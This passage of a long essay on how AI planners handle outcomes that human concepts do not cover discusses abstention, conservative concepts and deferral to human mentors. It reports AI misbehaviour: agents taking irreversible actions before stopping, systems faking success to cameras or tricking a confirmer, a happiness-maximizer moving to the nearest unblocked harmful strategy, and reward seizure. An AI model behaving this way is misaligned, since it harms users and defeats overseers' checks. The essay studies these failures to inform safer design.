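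A learner that never makes a mistake may also have to abstain very often. Suppose the true function is a conjunction, which returns "true" only if certain of n yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that may guess can find it with at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must abstain whenever it is unsure may abstain a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2), which is roughly a million for 40 conditions.

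Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, don't require anyone to reveal the truth about new cases. They consider systems like one that learned to read lung scans before 2019 and might miss the signs of COVID-19. The learner receives labelled examples from one distribution, P, and unlabelled cases from another, Q, which may be completely different. It returns a classifier and a set of cases on which to use it. The requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

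(share of P it rejects) + (share of Q it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled examples. It then looks for another function in the permitted class that agrees with the classifier on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases, and rejects the cases where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such function is left. The true function is in the permitted class, so if the classifier were still wrong on many of the remaining cases, the search would have continued.

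With n labelled and n unlabelled cases, the algorithm rejects at most a share ε* of P and errs on at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For d = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million cases of each kind, the learner errs on at most about 2.2 per cent of Q.

This guarantee assumes that the true function belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, that it stays the same between training and use, and that the learner sees the new cases in advance. If the value of a state does not exist until people decide it, there is no true function to learn for that state.

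Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee allows the algorithm to abstain often. Suppose it must judge whether a patient has recovered, and each candidate classifier answers "yes" if m is at most some threshold t. Every covered patient counts as recovered, so a classifier that always answers "yes" fits them, and so does one with t = 0.2. These two classifiers disagree about new patients with m above 0.2, so the algorithm will reject all of those patients, however many there are. Goldwasser and colleagues' bound on rejections on Q includes an added term for the distance between P and Q. When P and Q do not overlap, this distance is 1, so the bound allows the algorithm to reject every new case.

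The bound on errors is also weaker for a planner than it looks, because it limits only the share of cases the learner gets wrong, and a planner picks a single case. If the learner misjudges 2 per cent of 1,000 plans, a planner that chooses the plan with the most impressive outcome may well choose one of the 20 misjudged plans.

### Ranking plans when some values are missing

Suppose the AI now abstains on every uncovered state. Its value function is then partial, assigning 6 to plan A and no number to B or C. Such a function ranks only some pairs of plans. Plan A is better than a covered plan D with an organ function of 5, but it is not better than, worse than, or equally as good as plan B.

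Even a small chance of reaching an uncovered state can leave a whole plan without a value. If a plan leads to a covered state worth 6 with probability 0.99 and to an uncovered state with probability 0.01, its expected value is 5.94 plus 0.01 times an unknown number. Without a limit on that number, the plan cannot be assigned a value. Some plans can still be compared. If another plan has the same chance of leading to the same uncovered state but otherwise leads to a state worth 7, the unknown term cancels and the second plan is better by 0.99.

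A partial ordering does not determine what the planner should do when the plans that matter are unranked. An example from Li, Littman and Walsh shows that "I don't know" alone does not settle the choice either. An agent repeatedly crosses a network and wants the lowest-cost path. From the costs it has observed, it can calculate the cost of some edges it has never crossed, but one edge remains unknown. The agent provisionally assumes that this edge costs nothing, so it tries the path through it and finds that the path costs 12, while its usual path costs 13. Treating the unknown as good is sensible when a bad surprise means a few extra steps, but a planner that treated plan B the same way would operate on the patient to find out whether the plan was good.

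The medical planner could follow one of several more cautious rules. To compare them, suppose the patient's current treatment keeps organ function at 4 with no synthetic tissue, so continuing it is worth 4.

| Rule | Plans A, B and C available | Only B and C available |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any plan that may enter an uncovered state | A | no plan |
| Choose any plan that no other plan beats | A, B or C | B or C |
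| Refuse uncovered plans, and fall back if none remain | A | current treatment |

Choosing any unbeaten plan is consistent with the partial ordering but offers no protection. This rule excludes plan D, which A beats, but allows plan B, however bad B may be. The planner also needs a way to pick among the unbeaten plans, and if it picks the one with the highest x, it is using U1.

The rule can even lead the planner to an outcome that it ranks below the plan it started with. Suppose it starts with plan A and somebody offers to exchange it for B. The two are unranked, so it may accept. It may then exchange B for D, which are also unranked, and end with a value of 5 when it could have kept 6. To avoid this, the planner must remember the options it has turned down and never accept one that is worse than any of them.

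Refusing any plan that may enter an uncovered state protects the patient as long as a good covered plan exists. But "may" needs a threshold, since almost every plan has some small chance of an outcome nobody has a concept for. A threshold of zero might rule out every plan. With a threshold of one in a thousand, an uncovered outcome worth −1,000 could lower an allowed plan's expected value by up to 1, and one worth −1,000,000 could lower it by up to 1,000. The threshold therefore limits the danger only if something else limits how bad an uncovered state can be.

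In practice, this rule also ranks uncovered states below every covered state, although the AI claims no value for them. Suppose plan A is unavailable, the current treatment has stopped working, and the only covered outcome is complete organ failure, with a value of 0. The planner would let the organ fail rather than choose plan C, even though U1, U2 and U3 all assign plan C a value above 7.

### Fallback actions

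A fallback action is what the AI does when it has no approved plan. Without a fallback, the AI still leaves the patient in some state, so somebody should choose that state deliberately.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use a fallback. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and an intermediate amount c for a fallback. A model with probability p of success gets an average reward of p by trying, so it should try only when p exceeds c. This is Chow's rule again, with a rejection penalty of 1 − c.

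Getting a model to learn the rule is harder than stating it. In one test an agent could solve a maze within 50 steps or walk to a safe square through an always-clear passage. With c = 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced agents that always went to the safe square and never tried the maze. Arora and colleagues trace this to a vanishing training signal: once an agent almost always does the same thing, it rarely sees the alternatives, and ordinary training hardly changes it. Their repair is to maximize

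(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

which still pushes the agent away from constant fallback when success has become rare.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version made errors on 8.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 79.1 per cent for a model rewarded only for success. The cautious version abstained on more than 70 per cent of attempts. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than the other model's, which was at most 20.9 per cent, so it had at least a seventh fewer successes.

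These results depend on a fallback that is known to be acceptable. The safe square can always be reached, and declining to answer a mathematics problem does no harm. The medical planner has a comparable fallback only while the current treatment keeps the patient in a state that human concepts cover.

### Steering towards clear cases

A planner can reduce its losses by looking for plans whose outcomes human concepts cover better, though these may not be among the first it considers. As in the diamond example, it needs only one plan whose outcome is clearly good, so it does not have to judge the unclear ones.

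For the medical planner, this could mean changing plan C so that surgeons replace less tissue. If they could stop at m = 0.2 and still achieve an organ function of 7, the new plan would be covered and worth 7. It would beat plan A by 1 point and fall 2 points short of the organ function in plan B. The AI loses less by refusing uncovered plans when it can invent more covered ones.

This seems to be the best argument for abstention, but it works only if the planner can identify clear cases and if plans that start in the covered region stay there. A patient with a synthetic fraction of 0.2 today may reach 0.4 in five years if the material spreads. A planner that evaluates only the day after surgery would approve a plan that later leaves the covered region.

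Steering can also bias a planner too far toward keeping things as they are. Human concepts cover the kinds of lives people have already led, so an AI with influence over more than one patient could keep outcomes clear by preventing people from trying anything new, including changes they would welcome.

### When even inaction leads to uncovered states

Suppose a patient already has synthetic tissue that spreads by itself and that surgeons cannot remove. Even if they do nothing, m will pass 0.2 within a year, and plans B and C would take it there sooner. The current treatment is no longer a covered fallback and no other plan is covered, so refusing uncovered plans rules out every option. All the options are unbeaten, and abstention gives no reason to prefer any of them.

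The planner could choose the option that enters uncovered states last. This helps if the delay gives doctors time to learn more or gives the planner time to consult them. But the partial value function alone doesn't support this choice, because waiting might give the patient one more good year and then a much worse state than plan C would have produced. Preferring delay assumes either that something useful will happen in the meantime or that the later states are about equally good.

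This situation may be common over long periods. Technology and institutions change whether or not a particular AI acts, and in fifty years many ordinary states of the world may fall outside today's concepts. But for a single operation next week, inaction usually has a familiar result, so abstention works much better for short tasks with a stable default than for long-term plans.

### Whether language models abstain when they should

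All of these rules assume that an AI abstains when it has reason to. Researchers have tested this in language models, mostly with questions that have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks what dose of a drug to give it. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or depend on personal opinion. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88 per cent of a sample checked by people.

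The models' performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. On average, two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 per cent less than the versions they came from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped without causing many needless abstentions.

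The problem persists in newer tests. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) turned answerable questions about images and documents into 2,079 unanswerable ones and found limited abstention in frontier models and a trade-off between abstention and accuracy.

Tests of actions are more relevant to a planner. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks for models that use software tools. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25 per cent.

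Each of 17 models attempted each task once. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent. On average the models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should act and 59.1 per cent when they should abstain. They abstained no more reliably when an action would change something than when the task was only to report information. Several agents abstained too late. They noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after taking the irreversible step of cancelling the flight, which left the traveller without one.

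Newer models in the Claude family abstained correctly 13 percentage points more often than older ones, and newer models in the Gemini family 22 points more often. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at abstaining.

Unanswerable questions only partly resemble uncovered values. The questions about opinions and moral dilemmas in AbstentionBench come closest, because they may have no single correct answer. But a person wrote or labelled every question and could recognize what was wrong with it, whereas an uncovered state may involve a difference that people have no words for. In the case of the mirrored dog, the question would be "Is the dog healthy?", which looks answerable. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates questions that are unanswerable in themselves from those that a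 particular model cannot answer. An uncovered value may fit neither category, because if it depends on a decision that people have not yet made, more knowledge would not help.

The tests are therefore weak evidence that a model would detect an uncovered state. They are better evidence about what it would do with a state that something else has already flagged, and those results are discouraging. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had shown the model that reason. A flag in the model's input may not be enough, so it would be safer for separate software to remove flagged plans before the model can carry them out.

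### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

Abstention is safe when the planner refuses uncovered plans and has a good covered alternative. Without that alternative, safety depends on the fallback, and if the fallback is also uncovered, the known values set no limit on how bad the result could be. If the planner may instead choose any unbeaten plan, there is no such limit even when a good covered alternative is available.

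The loss in competitiveness, 3 points of organ function here, will probably grow as AIs become more capable and find more plans that human concepts do not cover. Inventing better plans that those concepts do cover can recover some of the loss.

An AI that assigns no value to plan C cannot assign one that the doctors would reject, so its claims are faithful, but its choices may not be. If replacing 20% of an organ is already routine, a doctor might readily endorse replacing 30% and be horrified by replacing 90%. An AI that refuses every uncovered plan would refuse the 30% replacement as well as the 90% one.

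## Conservative concepts that exclude unfamiliar cases

A planner can answer "no" to unfamiliar cases instead of abstaining on them. Suppose its goal is a healthy patient. When asked whether plan C would achieve this, a planner that abstains gives no answer, while one with a narrow concept of "healthy" answers that the plan would fail, because no patient known to be healthy has had that much synthetic tissue. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this approach in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. A conservative concept is a simple concept that fits the known examples and includes as few other cases as possible.

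In his example, someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is a little longer and much narrower, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it only lists the examples, so an AI that used it could never produce a new member of the category.

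### Trading simplicity against narrowness

This choice can be written as an optimization. Among the sets G that contain every accepted example and no rejected one, choose the set that minimizes

L(G) + λ · μ(G).

Here L(G) is the number of bits needed to describe G, μ(G) measures how many cases G admits, and λ is the largest number of bits we would add to the description to exclude one more case. For example, let μ count the numbers between 1 and 100 that G admits, and suppose it takes 7 bits to name a number, 5 to say "odd" and 8 to say "prime".

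| Rule | Bits | Numbers admitted | Best of the four when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 5 | 50 | below 0.34 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 19 | 9 | 0.34 to 1.5 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 22 | 7 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 28 | 4 | above 2 |

Commenters on Yudkowsky's article suggested that an ordinary classifier would do the same job if its training penalized a false "yes" a hundred times as heavily as a false "no". But "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven examples, so no penalty for mistakes would count against it. Training also has to penalize admitting cases that nobody has labelled, which μ does in the formula.

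Statisticians have studied a close relative of this problem. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, look for the smallest set that contains at least a share α of the cases a source produces, given n examples from that source. One of their methods minimizes μ(G) + 2φ(G), where φ(G) is a penalty that grows with the length of the description:

φ(G) = √((L(G) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

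The chosen set must contain at least a share α − φ(G) of the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then contains at least a share α − 2φ(G) of the cases the source will produce. For a 20-bit rule, 10,000 patients, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.03, so with probability at least 95 per cent the rule will accept at least 89 per cent of future patients of the same kind. This limits how often the rule rejects familiar patients, but not how bad an unfamiliar patient's state could be if the rule accepts it.

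### The choice of measure and features

Scott and Nowak assume that somebody supplies μ. The choice of μ can determine whether the medical planner draws a boundary. Suppose the rule "m ≤ 0.2" takes 6 more bits than a rule that ignores m, and λ = 10. If μ treats equal intervals of m as equally large, the boundary excludes 0.8 of the range and saves 8 bits, so it is worth drawing. Now suppose the organ has room for ten billion synthetic cells and the planner records the base-10 logarithm of their number, which ranges from 0 to 10. A fraction of 0.2 is two billion cells, or 9.3 on this scale. If μ treats equal intervals of the logarithm as equally large, the same boundary excludes only 0.07 of the range and saves 0.7 bits, so the planner leaves it out and accepts plan B.

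Better knowledge of the familiar cases does not remove this dependence. A common way to find unusual cases is to estimate the probability density of the data and reject the points where it is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even when the density is known exactly, changing the features can reverse which points look unusual without losing any information. Under weak assumptions, one can choose features that make the density the same everywhere, so that no point looks more unusual than any other. This is Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again, except that here the choice of features determines which cases count as rare.

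The measure is therefore a guess about where the bad cases are. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that many classic methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible cases. This may be reasonable for some industrial faults, but nobody has evidence that it is reasonable for bad outcomes that have never occurred.

The choice of features also matters. A planner that describes patients only by x cannot draw a boundary at m = 0.2, while one that tracks many features may draw too many boundaries. If it accepts only patients in the middle 95 per cent on each of 100 independent features, it will accept 0.6 per cent of ordinary patients, because almost everyone is unusual on at least one feature. A penalty on description length helps, since each additional boundary takes more bits to describe, but it does not identify which features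 should have a boundary.

### Burritos and the causes of appearances

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a safe-to-eat burrito. Its designers show it five burritos and five other objects. If none of them is poisonous, the simplest rule that separates them will not involve poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might then avoid botulinum and still use ricin. If they add ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would draw a narrow boundary around the five good burritos. Because none of these contains poison, the boundary could exclude even poisons the designers haven't thought of.

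Yudkowsky wants the AI to draw the boundary of a concept such as "burrito" around the causes of its observations, as its world model describes them. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so any boundary drawn around camera images would admit both or neither. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* recounts a real case in which researchers trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot placed the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Adding information about the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

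Adding sensors will not always stop an AI from faking success. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider an AI that is supposed to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead hold a printed picture in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and trick a person into pressing the button that confirms success. They propose comparing states by what they predict about future observations. The picture and the sandwich look the same now, but they would look different if the camera moved. This resembles the commuting test for concept maps and has a similar gap, because an AI that connected its own sensors to a sufficiently good simulation would make every future observation match. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a state's history may help, since just before entering the simulation the AI could still have looked and found no sandwich.

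A boundary around causes also has to be sensitive to the causes that matter. A lethal amount of toxin can weigh less than a spoonful of rice, so if the boundary measures differences in ingredients by weight, a poisoned burrito lies well inside it.

### Familiar plans as well as familiar outcomes

Conservatism can apply to the way an AI reaches its goal. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machines to assemble a burrito, because burritos are usually made by cooking. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then has to move a box across a room. The AI's character can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground. Familiar methods can still be bad ones. A conservative planner with the goal of making people smile might give them heroin, an existing drug with a known effect.

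Familiar steps can also add up to an unfamiliar result. *Worrying about the Vase* describes a related method called whitelisting, in which an AI may change the objects around it only in listed ways. If the list allows a change from one class of object to a second, and from the second to a third, it also allows the direct change from the first to the third. Suppose the medical planner is approved to replace a tenth of an organ in one step. Nine approved steps turn a wholly living organ into the organ of plan B. A planner therefore needs a boundary around outcomes even if every step it takes is ordinary.

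When an unusual method is better in every other respect, the planner can ask the user about the unusual step before acting, instead of rejecting the plan. For plan C, it might report that everything is routine except the final synthetic fraction of 0.3. This is much easier to check than the whole plan, although the user may still not know how to judge a fraction of 0.3.

### Proposals and Christiano's objections

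Taylor and colleagues turned the idea into a research problem. They imagine an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a screwdriver. People want a fairly average one. If the AI uses the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it might make a tiny one because that is cheaper, and if it uses the narrowest concept, it might make nothing because it cannot exactly reproduce any screwdriver it has seen.

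The obvious methods all have weaknesses. A classifier can be very confident about a strange object that resembles nothing in its training data, and training it on some of these objects still leaves others it hasn't seen. One could instead train a second system to distinguish screwdrivers the AI makes from real ones, and train the AI to fool it. But the second system might reject every attempt because the AI lacks the exact shade of paint. The AI could also match only a few important features, but it would have to extract the right ones. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the concept could contain only the cases that are unambiguously positive given the training data. They leave open whether "conservative concepts" are a natural category or merely match an intuition.

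Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, doubted that the problem needed this kind of work. Commenting on the burrito example, he proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make whatever is most likely to be one. If U1, U2 and U3 are equally probable, plan C is certain to be worth at least 6, while plan B has only a one-in-three chance of this. This method would accept C, which the narrow boundary rejects. Yudkowsky replied that the most probable burrito may still be an extreme one. If the bad examples are stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might push freshness far beyond anything a person has eaten. He thought a wide range of hypotheses, including "a burrito can be too fresh", might prevent this, but was not guaranteed to.

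In a later comment, Christiano separated two problems. In the first, the AI must extend "burrito" to new cases as people intend, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, "burrito" means whatever some usable procedure would identify as a burrito, given enough time. If a learner rewarded by that procedure could learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it could collect the reward by making definite burritos. It would therefore have a reason to be cautious, and nobody would need to design conservatism separately. The judge applying the procedure would have to be stronger than the AI making the burritos, but would need to examine only about 1 per cent of them. It could use 50 times the AI's resources on each and still use half as many overall. Yudkowsky doubted that such a judge could exist, since the AI might seize control of the reward or use a poison that the judge's builders did not know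 about.

Christiano's position is plausible for poison, because a laboratory test can show whether a burrito is toxic. It helps less with plan B. If no procedure can settle what a nine-tenths synthetic organ is worth, the planner faces the version of the problem that Christiano thought hopeless. A narrow boundary lets the planner act without solving that version.

### What one-class classification has achieved

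The established technique closest to a conservative concept is one-class classification, which learns a boundary from instances of a concept with few or no examples of anything else. One older method, support vector data description, fits the smallest sphere around the examples. Such methods work on features that people choose in advance. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how neural networks can learn the features as well, which has considerably improved anomaly detection in large collections of images and text. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) surveys more than 160 papers from 2019 to 2024, including work that combines neural networks with the older boundary methods.

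These difficulties matter for states that human concepts do not cover. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector that has learned what cats look like and should reject a dog. Compared pixel by pixel, a white cat may be closer to a white dog than to other cats. The detector needs features such as whiskers and slit pupils, but it is unclear how to make a network learn the relevant features without labelled anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh recall that models that had learned the distribution of small photographs of animals and vehicles did not recognize pictures of house numbers as unusual.

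Examples of real anomalies may help. Experiments in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* suggest that, contrary to an earlier view, neural networks trained to distinguish normal images from sample anomalies detect anomalies at least as well as networks that estimate the boundary directly, when the samples are natural images. But the medical planner's designers have no sample outcomes of plan B, and would not know how to label them if they did.

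These detectors also look for rare states, which human concepts may still cover. Doctors have no trouble judging whether a patient with a rare blood group is healthy, for example. But a detector trained only on photographs and organ scans would not flag the mirrored dog as unusual. One-class classification can help draw a boundary once the model contains the right features, but it provides little assurance that the model contains them.

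### Goals and prohibitions

A narrow concept of "healthy patient" restricts the planner, because the planner may pursue only outcomes that fall under it. A narrow concept of "harm" gives the planner more freedom, because it prohibits fewer outcomes. Suppose the planner has learned "harm" from bleeding, infection and organ failure, and counts as few other cases as possible. It then does not count whatever might be wrong with plan B as harm, so the prohibition does not apply.

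Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this problem with an AI that maximizes human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then switches to cocaine, and when they penalize every known drug, it sets out to invent a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then considers paying humans to do it, and finally designs an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty covers little beyond the behaviour the programmers have just seen. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, which makes a close substitute attractive.

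Prohibitions therefore need broad boundaries. One way to draw a broad boundary is to learn a narrow concept of "harmless" and prohibit everything outside it. Arbital recommends this approach, proposing that AIs work within approved categories instead of considering every conceivable plan that isn't on a list of forbidden ones.

But the words "goal" and "prohibition" do not always show which boundary is safe. What matters is which answer allows the AI to act.

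| Instruction | Answer that allows action | Safer boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Make the patient healthy | "This outcome is healthy" | Narrow "healthy" |
| Do no harm | "This outcome is not harmful" | Broad "harm" |
| Operate on anyone who is not healthy | "This person is not healthy" | Broad "healthy" |

The last instruction shows how a definite "no" can go wrong. A man with a synthetic fraction of 0.3 may work, walk and feel well, but under the boundary m ≤ 0.2 he is not healthy, so a planner with this instruction would operate on him. An abstaining planner would leave him alone. Similarly, a broad concept of harm is safe in "do no harm" but dangerous in "prevent all harm", where it gives the AI more reasons to interfere. A system that receives all of these instructions needs both a narrow and a broad boundary for the same word. Cases between the two boundaries are then neither clearly healthy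 nor clearly unhealthy, which brings back a form of abstention.

### Optimization inside the boundary

If the concept's boundary matches the covered region, a planner can safely search inside it for the best outcome, because the transferred values are valid there. A boundary learned from examples only approximates that region, and a strong planner will tend to find the places where the approximation is poor. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimizer will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. A conservative concept limits each variable, but these limits may not be enough to make the search safe.

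Suppose that the planner describes patients by 20 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 among familiar patients, and that its boundary only requires each feature to stay within this range. If performance improves slightly as each feature rises, the planner will choose a state in which all 20 are close to 1. This state is inside the boundary, but the chance that an ordinary patient has all 20 features above 0.9 is 0.1²⁰, so almost certainly no such patient has ever existed. A boundary around combinations of features would exclude this state, but it would need a much longer description and far more data.

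The AI could also prefer typical cases to the best admissible one, much as people want an average screwdriver. This gives up some performance even among familiar cases. Yudkowsky also considers treating a case as unfamiliar if it is the only admissible one with some special property the planner seeks. He sees a difficulty with this, because anything the AI plans is special at least in having been planned by the AI. He does not claim that conservatism would withstand a very powerful optimizer, and offers it as one safeguard among several.

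### Good outcomes outside the boundary

With the boundary at m = 0.2, the planner rejects B and C and chooses plan A. This makes it as safe as a planner that abstains and refuses uncovered plans, provided the boundary does not admit something worse, but it also gives up the same 3 points of organ function. A comment on Arbital's list of open problems says more generally that a conservative agent remains at "a significant disadvantage" against one without such limits.

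The boundary could also persist long after it stops being useful. A concept of "successfully treated" learned from the patients of 1900 would have excluded everyone with a transplanted kidney. People widened the concept as they gained experience with transplants, but a planner that never produces an unfamiliar outcome gives them no such experience. The planner could widen the boundary itself, for instance to m = 0.3, which would admit plan C, but as with the iteration argument, the original judgements would not support the change.

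This approach is less faithful than abstention. The doctors might well call plan C's patient healthy if they met him, but the conservative planner has called him unhealthy, while the abstaining planner has made no judgment. The conservative planner can avoid misleading the doctors by recording whether each "no" comes from poor organ function or from an unfamiliar synthetic fraction. They would then know that plan C failed only because nobody had judged a case like it.

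## Deferring to humans

A planner that cannot value a state can defer to a person, who judges the state instead. Deferral can recover good plans that the planner would lose by abstaining or by using narrow concepts. But it takes the person's time, and the person may be wrong.

### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose only plans A and B are available, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 9 or 0. Asking a doctor about it costs c. She always approves a good plan B, but she also approves a bad one with probability e. If she rejects B, the planner carries out plan A. On average, asking yields

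½ · 9 + ½ · (1 − e) · 6 − c = 7.5 − 3e − c.

Plan A yields 6 for certain, so asking the doctor is better only if c is below 1.5 − 3e. That limit is 1.5 points for a perfect doctor and 1.2 for one who misses a tenth of the bad plans. If she misses half of them, asking is no better than Plan A even when c is 0.

The tolerable error rate also depends on how bad a plan can be. If a bad plan B were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the term 3e would become 503e, and e would have to be below 0.3 per cent even if asking carried no penalty. Asking about states that could be disastrous therefore requires a much more accurate judge.

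The formula assumes even odds that plan B is good, but the covered patients provide no evidence for those odds. If the planner assigns probability p to B being good, asking beats plan A when c is below 3p − 6e(1 − p). Once p exceeds two-thirds, B has a higher expected value than A even without asking, and asking improves on B by only 6(1 − p)(1 − e) − c. With p = 0.99 and e = 0.1, that is 0.054 − c. A planner that is wrongly confident about an uncovered state will therefore calculate almost no benefit from asking. It would be safer to require the planner to ask about every flagged state, however confident it is.

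An answer is worth more if it applies to many patients. If a hundred patients face the same choice, the cost per patient falls to c/100, but a wrong approval harms all of them. To reuse answers, the planner has to know which cases are similar enough.

### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can safely reuse a person's answers. It defines a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair, such as a serious medical error. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy M, which need not be the best one, and, when asked, shows the agent the action M(x).

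Let μ(x, y) be the probability of getting through a round without a catastrophe after taking action y in situation x. Multiplying these probabilities over all T rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. As T grows, the total regret should approach zero, and so should the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor.

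The agent can learn from earlier answers because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, M(x)) − μ(x, M(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when the agent faces x but copies what the mentor did in x′. The assumption limits this change to at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same response as a 3.1 mm spot. If the mentor always chooses the safest action, the assumption follows from Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change.

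Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that with local generalization alone, the worst-case regret goes to 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero. A mentor could then avoid catastrophe with certainty while the agent almost certainly causes one. The proof divides the range of x, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.

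With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and half that on average. But if the agent may ask only 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001 per cent.

The agent can succeed if it also knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then works as follows:

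1. A default learner keeps a weight on each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. The agent searches the cases in which it asked because a situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action. If even the nearest of these is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks in a small random share of rounds, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.

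The second step compares only cases with the same action, so the doctor's choice of plan A for a similar patient does not justify plan B. The default learner limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the loss from each departure.

When an adversary picks the situations, the regret is at most of the order of

d · L · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where d measures how hard the class of policies is to learn. The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithm and a factor for how widely the situations are spread. The regret therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds with a question.

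### Earning rewards when errors are permanent

An agent could avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to an agent that also has to earn rewards. The agent's actions can permanently change which states it can reach, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another leads to low rewards forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without help. Some earlier work avoided the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from wherever it ends up, so an agent in Hell counts as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards the agent and the mentor earn when both start in the same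 state.

They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the required sense also keeps this new regret low. The proof divides the regret into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in those states. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

so the average regret per round goes to zero.

These guarantees may take a very long time to become useful. If patients differ only in x and m, then n = 2, and this expression gives 100,000 questions in a million rounds. With 100 features it gives about 930,000, so the planner might ask about almost every patient. The bound on average regret, with its logarithm restored and every constant set to 1, is about 1.4 after a million rounds with two features. Rewards range only from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The bound falls below 0.01 only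 after roughly 10²² rounds.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weakness for the number of questions to grow almost as fast as T, and suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce that number. They also note that their agent must measure the distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

### When the mentor does not understand the state

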